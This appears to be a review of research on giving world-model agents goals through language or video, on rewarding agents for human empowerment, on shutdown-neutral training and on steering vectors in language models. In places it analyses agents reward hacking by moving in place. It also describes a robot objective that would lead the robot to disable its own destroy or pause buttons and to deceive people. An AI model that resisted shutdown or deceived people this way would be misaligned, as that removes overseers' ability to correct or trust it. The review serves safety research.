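The program could check every judgement because the test's two worlds contained only 48 kinds of case, and Balogh had the correct answer for each. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver never had to supply a list of correct answers, but their agent could not tell when its internal model was wrong.

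## World-model agents given a goal in words or images

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent needed many rewards from its caregiver before it could predict them. Describing the goal would take less effort. Networks trained on captioned videos already associate the word "running" with pictures of running, and researchers have used these networks to give agents a goal as a sentence or a short video. These agents have world models, so they resemble the agent in Byrnes's plan more than PPO policies do.

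### How a Dreamer agent learns

The usual starting point is DreamerV3, released in 2023, which learns its behaviour from sequences that its own world model generates. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, describe that world model as six networks. They work together as follows:

1. A sequence model keeps a running memory, h, which it updates from the previous situation and the previous action. An encoder compresses the current picture into a short code, z. Together, h and z form the latent state.
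2. Before each picture arrives, a dynamics predictor guesses its code from h alone.
3. A decoder redraws the picture from the latent state. Two other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.
4. Training adjusts all six networks to reduce their errors on recorded experience.
5. The agent then practises in imagination. It starts from a recorded latent state, a policy called the actor picks an action, the dynamics predictor supplies the next latent state, and the reward predictor scores it. This repeats for a fixed number of steps.
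6. A critic learns to forecast the total reward of the imagined sequences, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high totals.

In the real environment, the agent encodes each picture and the actor picks an action. The agent adds the new experience to the records, and the cycle repeats.

Leaving out the reward and continuation predictors, the world model's loss for a picture x_t is

$$L_t = -\ln p(x_t|h_t,z_t) + D_{\text{KL}}\left[q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\right]$$

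The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the image poorly, and the second when the encoder's code differs from the one the dynamics predictor predicted. The latent state therefore tends to hold whatever helps reconstruct images and predict the next ones, which may not be what the designer cares about.

The critic learns to match a target that combines imagined rewards with its own later forecasts:

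$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here r_t is the predicted reward and v_{t+1} is the critic's forecast for the next state. The target relies mostly on imagined rewards when λ is near 1 and mostly on the critic when λ is near 0.

A world model does not resolve the confusion between the coin and the wall, because the reward predictor can learn to predict reward from the wall instead of the coin, just as a PPO agent's critic can.

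### Where a designer could insert a concept

The simplest place to specify the concept is the reward predictor. A designer can replace its output with a measure of how well each imagined state matches the concept, then train a new actor and critic in imagination. The rest of the world model does not depend on the task, so it can work for many goals.

A designer could instead edit the critic, raising its forecast for latent states that contain the concept. As in PPO, this would not change the behaviour of an agent that has finished training. If the actor kept training in imagination, it would start to seek those states. But the critic would also keep learning from predicted rewards that do not reflect the edit, so the designer would have to freeze the critic or change the reward predictor as well.

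Some agents plan without an actor. They predict the results of several possible action sequences, score each result and carry out the sequence with the best score. Changing the scoring rule changes the next decision, with no further training. This design is the closest of the three to Byrnes's plan. If such a planner also used a critic to estimate what would happen after each predicted sequence ended, editing the critic would take effect just as quickly.

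### GenRL: translating a prompt into target states

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward predictor. It connected a Dreamer-style world model to InternVideo2, a network trained on videos and text. InternVideo2 converts an eight-frame clip or a sentence into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. A sentence's embedding is similar to those of the clips it describes.

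GenRL needs two more networks to translate embeddings into the world model's latent states. One of these, the connector, takes a clip's embedding and predicts the latent states that the world model's encoder assigns to the same frames. It can learn this from any recorded video.

The second network, the aligner, is necessary because sentence embeddings lie in a somewhat different region from video embeddings. The researchers had no captions to train the aligner on, so they added random noise to video embeddings and trained it to remove the noise. They assumed that a sentence's embedding is like a noisy version of the matching video's. Without the aligner, the agent's average score over all the tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.17.

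A prompt such as "spider running fast" therefore becomes a sequence of eight target latent states. The reward for each imagined step is

$$r = \cos\left(g(s^{\text{imagined}}),\; g(s^{\text{target}})\right)$$

where g is the first layer of the decoder. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

An agent that starts on the ground has to get up before it can run, so comparing its first steps with the first frames of running would penalise it for getting up. GenRL slides the target along the imagined sequence to find the best match and starts the target's first frame there.

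For each environment, the researchers had 1.8 to 3.6 million recorded observations, without rewards or captions. Some came from an agent that explored freely, and the rest from agents learning particular tasks through ordinary rewards. The data therefore contained good but unlabelled examples of many tasks.

The 35 tasks involved four simulated bodies and a robot arm in a kitchen. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 1, GenRL averaged 0.80 on the 14 tasks that the data deliberately covered. A version that translated in the opposite direction, from latent states into embeddings, scored 0.70. The best agent without a world model scored 0.41. GenRL's scores ranged from 1.02 for making a two-legged walker stand to 0.35 for making a stick figure run.

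GenRL also outperformed the agents without world models on tasks that the data did not deliberately cover. It could learn a task by starting its practice from randomly generated latent states instead of returning to the recorded data, with only slightly lower scores.

Some failures came from the data. When asked to open a cabinet that it had probably never opened in the recordings, the arm sometimes reached for the cabinet but did not open it. Other failures came from the targets. Targets for static tasks often moved slightly, which lowered the scores. In Minecraft, the decoded targets matched the type of landscape in the prompt but were too blurry for a precise task such as attacking a zombie.

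The researchers adjusted the wording of the prompts to suit InternVideo2, which is biased towards human actions. For example, they used "praying" to make an agent sit on its knees. They also counted forward and backward flips as the same task because InternVideo2 has trouble telling directions apart. The agent's target is whatever InternVideo2 associates with the words, which may only be similar to what the designer meant.

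GenRL's decoder can turn the target states into pictures before the actor trains, so a designer can check whether they match the prompt. Someone who asks for running and sees a body lying down can change the prompt. This check works only if a picture can show whether the agent has achieved the goal.

### FOUNDER: counting the steps to a goal

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) retested GenRL in *FOUNDER* and found that it could earn a high reward without doing the task. Asked to turn on a light, a GenRL agent might only wave its arm near the switch. Its success rate on this task was zero in their tests, although Mazzaglia and colleagues had reported 0.46.

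An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the comparison uses two features, the arm's position and the light, and the target is (10, 1) because the arm fills much more of the picture. An arm in the right place with the light off gives (10, 0). The cosine between this and the target is about 0.995, so turning on the light would add only 0.005 to the reward.

FOUNDER uses a different target and a different measure from GenRL. It maps the prompt to a single goal state, while GenRL maps it to a sequence. FOUNDER learns this mapping by predicting the latent state at the end of each clip from the recordings, given the clip's embedding. This state includes the memory h, whereas GenRL compares only codes for single pictures.

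A further network, D, estimates how many steps separate two latent states. For two states that are c steps apart in a recorded sequence of length T, its training target is c/T. For states from different recordings, the target is 1, the maximum. The reward is then

$$r = -D(z, z_{\text{goal}})$$

If T is 50, an arm that waits ten steps short of turning on the light gets −0.2 at every step, compared with 0 at the goal. This difference of 0.2 gives the agent a much stronger reason to finish than a difference of 0.005 does.

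Wang and colleagues used 19 tasks, the same video-language network and mostly the same recordings as Mazzaglia and colleagues. They tried each combination of target and measure. The table shows the average scores, again with 0 for a random agent and 1 for an expert:

| Agent | Kitchen light | Walker running | Cheetah running | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL (sequence, cosine) | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
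| Sequence, step estimate | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Single goal state, cosine | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| FOUNDER (single goal state, step estimate) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The cosine worked perfectly with the light when there was a single goal state, so the cosine alone did not cause the failure there. Agents trained with the same combination ran fairly well at first, but as training went on, the reward they were maximising rose while their true performance fell. By the end they ran very badly, either making running movements on the spot or creeping forward extremely slowly.

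This is the same kind of reward hacking as the loops that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent learned. A designer who saw only the agent's own reward would have thought training was going well.

The step estimate presumably helps because a body in a running pose can look very similar to a moving one yet be many steps from running at speed. Wang and colleagues also compared each method's reward with the true reward on stored attempts at seven tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.54 for FOUNDER, 0.12 for GenRL and −0.02 for the version that used a single goal state and cosine similarity. When they used FOUNDER's reward to sort attempts into good and bad, every attempt classed as good was good, but more than half of the good attempts were classed as bad.

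Missing good attempts does less harm than rewarding bad ones. But even with perfect precision on stored attempts, a longer or more powerful search might find bad attempts that get rewarded. FOUNDER also had trouble with some tasks, scoring only 0.33 at moving a kettle. It scored 0.60 at turning on a burner, compared with 1.00 for the version with a cosine.

### Grounded World Model: scoring plans against a sentence

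Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, removed the need to translate embeddings into latent states. They built the world model inside Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a network that already matches videos with text, and never changed that network's weights. Their system has no actor or critic and chooses among possible movements of a robot arm:

1. A separate program proposes several movements.
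2. For each one, the system draws frames that show only the robot carrying out the movement, with everything else black.
3. The network encodes the current camera picture together with these frames.
4. A trained predictor estimates how the network would encode a real video of the result, including what happens to the objects.
5. The network's last part, the readout, converts this estimate into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of the instruction.
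6. The robot carries out the movement with the best match.

In symbols, the cost of a movement a under the instruction ℓ is

$$C(a) = -\cos\left(B(P(E(o,R(a)))),\; B(\ell, E(o))\right)$$

where o is the current picture, R draws the robot frames, E is the network's encoder, P is the predictor and B is the readout. Only P requires training, and it needs videos and the robot's movements but no descriptions of them.

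The main test is a set of simulated scenes called WISER. Each scene has four cubes and three printed pictures, and the robot's instruction is to put one of the cubes on one of the pictures. This gives 12 tasks in each of 24 scenes, or 288 in total. Li and colleagues trained the predictor on 1,728 demonstrations from one set of scenes, then tested the system on another set with different pictures, cube colours and wording. The 12 movements stayed the same, so the robot could already carry out every task but had to identify which one the instruction meant.

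| System | Success in the new scenes |
|---|---|
| Grounded World Model | 87% |
| With the true future instead of a prediction | 93% |
| With the true future and a smaller network of the same family | 33% |
| With no prediction of the result | 9% |
| With the future predicted as video, then encoded | 17% |
| With each instruction left whole | 73% |
| Ten fine-tuned robot policies, on average | 22% |

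Most of the fine-tuned policies were networks that map pictures and instructions directly to movements. Li and colleagues trained the policies on the same demonstrations, and they averaged 90% in the original scenes. In the new scenes, the policies still moved competently but often picked up the wrong cube or put it on the wrong picture.

Picking one of the 12 movements at random would succeed about 8% of the time, so the version with no prediction did hardly better than chance. It had information about where the arm would go but not where the cube would end up. The smaller network's result shows that the scoring also depends on how well the embedding network distinguishes between outcomes.

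The 87% depends on some help from the researchers, who split each instruction into picking up the cube and putting it down, and used a sensor in the gripper to determine which half applied. Splitting the instruction made the best fine-tuned policy worse, so the other policies were not obviously disadvantaged by going without this help.

They then trained a new predictor on about 75,000 recordings of real robots and 35,000 simulated ones. In one simulation, the instruction was to push a cube of a particular colour. In each of 300 trials, the planner carried out the movement with the best predicted match to the instruction among those it considered, but it moved the named cube at least 3 cm in only 153. It never moved any other cube. A good predicted match therefore did not guarantee that the push would succeed.

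The system succeeded in all 70 trials of 14 tasks in a different simulated scene when a program proposed complete grasps and placements. The main competing system, which uses a large vision-language model to identify the object, succeeded in 66. The new system succeeded in 65 with a camera on the opposite side, and the researchers had chosen the better camera after looking at both. On a real robot, the new system completed 55 of 60 pick or place tasks, compared with 52 for the competing system. The new system twice chose an object close to the target instead of the target itself.

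### What the tests separate

The three systems turn a match with the prompt into a score in different ways:

| System | Target | What scores well | When the score matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL | Eight latent states | Resembling the targets in order | While the actor trains |
| FOUNDER | One latent state | Being few predicted steps away | While the actor trains |
| Grounded World Model | One embedding | An imagined video that fits the instruction | At every decision |

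Only GenRL stores the goal entirely in the actor's weights. FOUNDER's actor receives the goal state as an input whenever it acts, and the Grounded World Model's planner needs the instruction for every decision. Changing the instruction changes what that planner pursues and leaves no trace of the old goal in its weights. Giving instructions this way is a good method for directing a robot, but it is closer to steering the agent than to making it value something.

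GenRL and FOUNDER mainly tested competence on named tasks. The researchers scored the agents with true reward functions that the agents had not trained on, which is how Wang and colleagues found the runners that stayed in place. Such scoring can show that an agent has missed its goal, but it is not a separating test.

Wang and colleagues came closest when they used video prompts that showed a different body from the agent's. For example, they trained the cheetah to run using a video of the two-legged walker running. FOUNDER scored best in 11 of 12 such tests. Because these tests separate the action in the video from the shape of the body performing it, they are good evidence of how FOUNDER interprets a prompt, but weaker evidence of what the trained actor would pursue if its surroundings changed.

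Of these, WISER comes closest to a separating test. All 12 movements are available, so a robot that follows the wrong feature ends up with the wrong cube or picture. The fine-tuned policies' errors look much like goal misgeneralization, although the policies learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. Li and colleagues also tested the model underlying the best of these policies before its robot training. It pointed to the right picture in 81% of the test cases, but the trained robot reached the right picture in only 51%. They caution that pointing and reaching are different tasks, so the gap does not show how much of the drop the training caused.

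The later robot tests rule out fewer explanations for the robot's success. One scene contained a banana, a cube and a bowl, and the robot picked up the banana when the instruction mentioned a fruit, something yellow or something edible. The banana was the only object that fitted any of these descriptions, so a planner that confused "fruit" with "yellow" would have done equally well. Adding a red apple and a yellow block would show whether the planner could tell the two apart.

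### Is the concept in the latent state?

A prompt can select a concept only if the world model represents it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) asked whether three kinds of agent, including DreamerV3, represent the physics of very simple environments such as CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to control a pole attached to it.

They call a world model faithful if it passes two tests. Different physical situations must have different latent states, and prediction must agree with reality. If r converts a physical situation s into a latent state, f gives the true result of action a, and f̂ is the model's prediction, then

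$$\hat{f}(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$$

Encoding a situation and then predicting the result of an action should give the same latent state as taking the action and then encoding what happened.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, both trained on reward, could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. When they learned from pictures, their predictions for CartPole departed from the true movement within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. The researchers suggest that these agents find shortcuts for the task, or that the actor and critic contain predictive information that the world model lacks. The third agent, LeWM, relies on its predictions to plan, and they were too inaccurate for it to earn high rewards.

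The researchers also trained probes to read physical quantities from the latent states. Positions were mostly easy to recover, with errors of up to 7% of those from a control with shuffled data. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% of the control's and were much larger for agents that learned from pictures than for those that received the physical quantities directly.

So DreamerV3 may represent an object's position much better than its speed. This could make "running" harder to specify than "standing", since the two can share a pose. It may also partly explain why some runners stayed in place, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not study FOUNDER, and FOUNDER's step estimate largely fixed the problem without a new world model.

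A designer who wants an agent to bring about a concept needs a model that predicts how actions affect the concept, as well as one that recognises it. In a demonstration on CartPole, the researchers added noise to the predictions of a perfect simulator and left the encoding unchanged. Probes still recovered every quantity perfectly, but a planner that used the noisy predictions earned less reward.

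Errors of this kind matter more when the reward comes from imagined states. An ordinary Dreamer agent keeps collecting real experience, so it has a chance to correct its mistakes. GenRL and FOUNDER agents learn from fixed recordings, so they can find an imagined route to the goal that does not work and never discover the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the world model may have no proper counterpart for parts of a prompt that the recordings do not cover.

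The latent states of these small agents are therefore poorly suited to representing an abstract concept. The embedding network in the Grounded World Model captures far more of what people mean by words, and can identify a tomato's colour as red. But the model's predictor learned only from videos of robot arms, so the model might recognise a described situation without being able to predict which actions would lead to it.

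### Editing the critic and keeping the goal

GenRL and FOUNDER train new critics for each task, and the Grounded World Model has no critic. So none of the three tests what happens when someone edits the value a trained critic gives to a chosen concept.

Benfeghoul and colleagues edited the latent state of a trained DreamerV3 agent while it was running. Before each action, they adjusted the memory h to make the agent's imagined futures less uncertain. This improved its performance in 3D navigation tasks without further training. The edit gave the agent a better estimate of its situation but did not change its values, so the result shows only that the actor responds to changes in the latent state.

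Researchers could test the critic directly in a world where coins give reward and gems do not. They would train a Dreamer agent, find the part of its latent state that represents gems, and raise the critic's value estimate whenever that part is active. They would then train the actor further on imagined trajectories and place the agent between a coin and a gem. Running the test with the critic frozen and again with it still learning would show whether the agent comes to prefer gems and how quickly ordinary updates erase the preference.

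*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) suggests how an agent might keep a goal while it learns new ones. The researchers trained a small network to guide a robot policy whose own weights stayed fixed. When the network practised in imagination, its reward came from a classifier that recognises success in latent states. They note that the network can learn to exploit the world model's errors this way, so they added a penalty for straying too far from the original policy's actions.

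While the network learned each new task, the world model also generated imagined attempts at the old ones, and a second penalty kept the network's choices in those attempts close to its earlier choices. Over eight simulated tasks learned in sequence, this method raised average success from 63.7% to 74.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 11.7%. In other experiments, a world model too inaccurate for learning new tasks was still accurate enough for rehearsing old ones.

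Rehearsal of this kind could keep an agent from losing a goal as it learns. But it preserves the agent's choices in imagined versions of familiar tasks, so it would preserve a proxy just as well as the target concept. It also gives no guidance about situations the agent did not face when it learned the goal.

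## Human control as the chosen concept

Most of the targets so far have been objects, places or movements, which a camera can record. People's ability to steer events is harder to designate, because it depends on what they could do as well as what they do. Some researchers have defined it mathematically and trained small agents to increase it. Because they supply the definition, their experiments test whether human control, as they define it, is a good target, not whether an agent can form its own concept of human control and come to value it.

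### Counting the places a person can reach

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, a quantity from information theory. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could bring about in a fixed number of steps, so eight reachable situations give 3 bits. The general formula is

$$E(s)=\max_{p(A)} I(A;S_T|s)$$

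where A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the situation that results, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions tells an observer about the result. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it doesn't depend on what the person wants.

The researchers illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, and opening A and D as well adds nothing.

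In their gridworld, heavy blocks surround a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal square. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that guess the goal from the person's moves. With the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side, 100 trials gave these results:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
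|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the real goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, real goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to move that block, because moving it gives the person another square to stand on. This assistant is slower because it also opens routes the person doesn't need.

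The researchers then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot program could override the player's controls but could not see the site. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot instead got a small bonus for the variance in the craft's final position over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus.

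The evidence that players felt more in control is weaker. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing.

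### Whether the person's action makes a difference

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum with the person's actual behaviour. Their "effective empowerment" is

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t;s^+|s_t)\right]$$

where a_t is the person's action and s⁺ is a situation some random number of steps later. If a person turns left and right equally often and the turns lead to different rooms, the action carries up to one bit of information about where the person ends up. If both turns lead back to the same room, it carries none.

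It also carries none if the person always turns left, however many rooms are open, because an observer could have predicted the turn. The measure therefore misses freedom that a person has but doesn't use.

The researchers estimate effective empowerment by training networks to predict later situations with and without knowing the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two predictions. They prove that, for a long enough horizon, effective empowerment puts a lower limit on the average reward the person gets. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations and that the person can eventually reach any situation. The second assumption largely rules out irreversible losses of control.

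In the block gridworld, this method and Du and colleagues' variance measure did about equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, the variance measure did worse than an assistant that acted at random, and the new method did much better. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated person trained to imitate human play:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Variance measure | Random assistant |
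|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant matched or beat the other two comparison methods in most of these cases, so it is the main baseline. Effective empowerment scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the effective empowerment assistant followed the person's lead. It waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

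### A locked door and eight goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and that a measure of it should allow for people's mistakes. Their robot gets its reward as follows:

1. The designers list the goals a person might have. Each is an event, such as standing in a particular square at a particular time.
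2. For each goal g, the robot estimates V_g, the probability that the person would achieve it if they wanted to.
3. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get X. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of X.
4. It combines the results for all the people h into a reward for the current situation.

With the settings used in the experiment, the formulas are

$$X_h=\sum_g V_g^2,\qquad U=-\Big(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}\Big)^{1.1}$$

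Squaring favours reliable options. Two goals that the person can achieve for certain give X = 2, while four that each succeed half the time give X = 1.

Suppose a person is in a room of two squares, and a locked door leads to six more. Each possible goal is to be in a particular square when a bell rings. With the door locked, the person can achieve two goals, so X is 2, the person has 1 bit of power, and the reward is −0.47. If the robot opens the door, X rises to 8, power to 3 bits and the reward to −0.10. If it opens the door but stands in the doorway, X stays at 2, so the robot also gains by moving aside. The robot never needs to know which square the person wants.

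If the person gets lost beyond the door and reaches each far square only half the time, X is 2 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.5, or about 1.8 bits, so the robot would gain by making the way easier to find. A second door with eight more squares behind it would raise X from 8 to 16 but improve the reward by only about 0.05, because most of the reward comes from helping people who have few options.

Heitzig and Potham's experiment used a similar gridworld in which the robot also had to fetch a key. The robot first learned how a person would act for each possible goal, then learned its own policy. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without a reward for any of them. But they report no comparison agent, and a robot rewarded for the number of squares the person can reach would presumably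 do the same.

The allowance for mistakes matters more in their calculations on paper. If the robot can choose how many options to offer, and β measures how accurately the person chooses, the best number is about

$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

where ζ is the power to which the robot raises each probability, here 2. With β at 3, the robot offers 19 options, whereas a robot maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham say their robot avoids overwhelming people. That seems generous, because a person choosing from those 19 options gets the intended one only about 53% of the time.

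### Choices that close off other choices

By hovering, the copilot kept the player's options open at the expense of the one the player wanted. Myers and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs their decision.

For human control, the most important choice of this kind is whether to switch the agent off for good. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives, so in most cases the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

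In one example, a person has an X of 100 with the robot's help. If the person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the destroy button at each step, the robot leaves the button working only if X would be at least about 92 without the robot. If the chance is 1 in 100, the robot always disables the button. It may also disable the pause button if the person would be almost powerless without its help. So the robot has more reason to stop people from switching it off as they come to depend on it more.

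The same reasoning leads the robot to withhold a pill that would put the person in a permanent coma, unless the person is extremely unlikely to take it. Many people would accept that result but reject the one about the button, although the formula treats both as permanent losses of options.

The robot may also increase people's measured power by deceiving them. In another example, each of two people does better to cooperate if they expect the other to defect, and to defect if they expect the other to cooperate. With correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects, and their chances of success are one third and 1. If the robot makes each of them falsely expect the other to defect, both cooperate and each has a three-quarters chance. The objective gives the most weight to the person with the least power, so it favours this deception.

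Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase total human power, so they are not clearly undesirable. This reply is weak because the objection is that the measure leaves out something people care about. Their practical suggestions are better. Designers could penalise the robot for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. They could also make it plan as if it might at any time start acting at random or against people's power, which would give it a reason to reduce people's dependence on it. Heitzig and Potham did not test either change experimentally. They also keep the robot from fully maximising its objective, in case the measure misses some aspect of power, and call for independent attempts to find failures.

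### Whose control

An assistant can empower one person by blocking another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) identifies 106 gridworld layouts in which an assistant that maximises its user's empowerment reduces a bystander's. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it lowered the user's reward across all the layouts. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that designers must choose whom to empower, and that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that takes power away from people.

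Heitzig and Potham's formula protects the least powerful by adding up 1/X instead of X. If two people have two options each, the robot can't improve its score by leaving one of them with a single option, however many it gives the other. But the protection weakens as the population grows. For three people with two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the others five each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is a better score.

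Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a general version of the formula from a set of axioms. It replaces 1/X with a quantity that depends on a parameter ξ, and it protects a person's last choice against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options each. The experiment's setting corresponds to ξ = 1, which protects against gains to only one other person. Protecting against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham worry that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme to readers, but the experiment's setting looks too weak for a large society.

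### Indifference to when an episode ends

Another approach to the off switch is to train an agent that doesn't care when it is used. Thornley and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and Cullen and colleagues extended it to deep reinforcement-learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). In their gridworlds, an agent collects coins and can influence how long the episode lasts. Two measurements describe its policy. With P(l) as the probability that an episode has length l, and C as the value of the coins collected, they are

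$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

$$\text{Usefulness}=\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C|l]}{\max\,\mathbb{E}[C|l]}$$

Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most that any policy could collect in an episode of the same length. Suppose a short episode allows two coins and a long one allows four:

| Invented agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
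|---|---|---|
| Always makes the episode long and gets four coins | 0 | 1 |
| Picks each length half the time, gets two coins or three | 1 | 0.875 |
| Picks each length half the time, gets no coins | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for coins would become the first of these. The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories (DReST), therefore gives a smaller reward when an agent repeats an episode length. In a simplified example, an agent plays two episodes, collecting as many coins as possible in an episode gives a reward of 1, and repeating a length halves the reward. Always choosing the long episode gives a total of 1.5. Choosing at random gives 1.75 on average, which is the best an agent can do if it can't remember its first choice.

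*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Cullen and colleagues' agents as nearly optimal on both measures in gridworlds. A neutral agent has no preference for a longer episode, so it has no reason to give up coins to get one. This removes the motive that leads Heitzig and Potham's robot to disable its destroy button. A neutral agent may still delay shutdown half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so. DReST trains an attitude to the agent's own future, using a reward that doesn't involve people, so the training gives the agent no reason to keep people informed or leave them any other kind of control.

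### A definition in the reward and a concept in the agent

A correct formula would not guarantee that the trained agent valued what the formula measures. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the agent learned to run right. Heitzig and Potham trained their robot on a single map, using a table that stores a separate value for each action in each situation. The table records that unlocking the door is a good move on that map but contains nothing the robot could apply to a new one, so the concept of human power exists only in the program that calculates the reward.

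This problem disappears if the robot uses the formula to choose every action, which Heitzig and Potham show how to do exactly in small games. The robot then pursues the measure itself, including any mistakes in it. But the measure depends on the designers' list of goals, the world model and the model of human behaviour. In a larger system, all three would have to come from learned models. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list of goals from the internal representations of language models, which contain far more about human aims than the latent states of small world-model agents do. They also warn that training could favour "convenient" but inaccurate models in which people appear to have more power than they do.

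*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies an empowerment objective to an agent that helps people write code. Because the agent is a language model, it presumably already has some concept of a person being in control. But the reward comes from the researchers' estimate of empowerment, and the agent could learn to get a high reward without using that concept.

Du and colleagues' four doors would make a good test of what an agent has learned. Researchers could train the agent in mazes where every door leads somewhere new, then give it one door that leads only to a room the person can already reach and another that is too small for the person. An agent that had only learned to open doors would open both, while one that had learned to value what the person can do would leave them shut and look for something else to move.

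## What has been checked in language models

Unlike the maze agents, large language models first learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then turn them into assistants by giving them examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), rewards (reinforcement learning), or both. Several of the small-agent findings now have counterparts in these models, though some of the parallels are loose.

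### From the cheese vector to weddings

The cheese vector led fairly directly to a method for text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector from two prompts instead of two pictures of a maze. If h₊ and h₋ are a layer's activations for the two prompts, activation addition changes the activations h for a new prompt to

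$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+}-h_{-})$$

where c sets the strength. When the researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

The main example was a steering vector for weddings in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The steered model still predicted unrelated text about as well as before. Weddings may have been a favourable case, since vectors for other topics increased how often the model discussed them by only 5 to 20%, and the one for art did not work. In OPT, another language model, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

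Adding the cheese vector had not made the mouse seek cheese more, perhaps because the network had already detected the cheese. Adding the wedding vector may work in the language model because it introduces a topic that the prompt had not raised. These tests measured what the model wrote about, so they provide little evidence of what it would pursue, since a model can keep mentioning weddings without trying to bring any about.

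### How reliable steering is, and what it costs

Later results have been less favourable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors made by contrastive activation addition for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-weight model. Such vectors often work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Braun found them more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. For example, if two pairs had differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average would be (1, 0), which resembles neither. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also cites evidence that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

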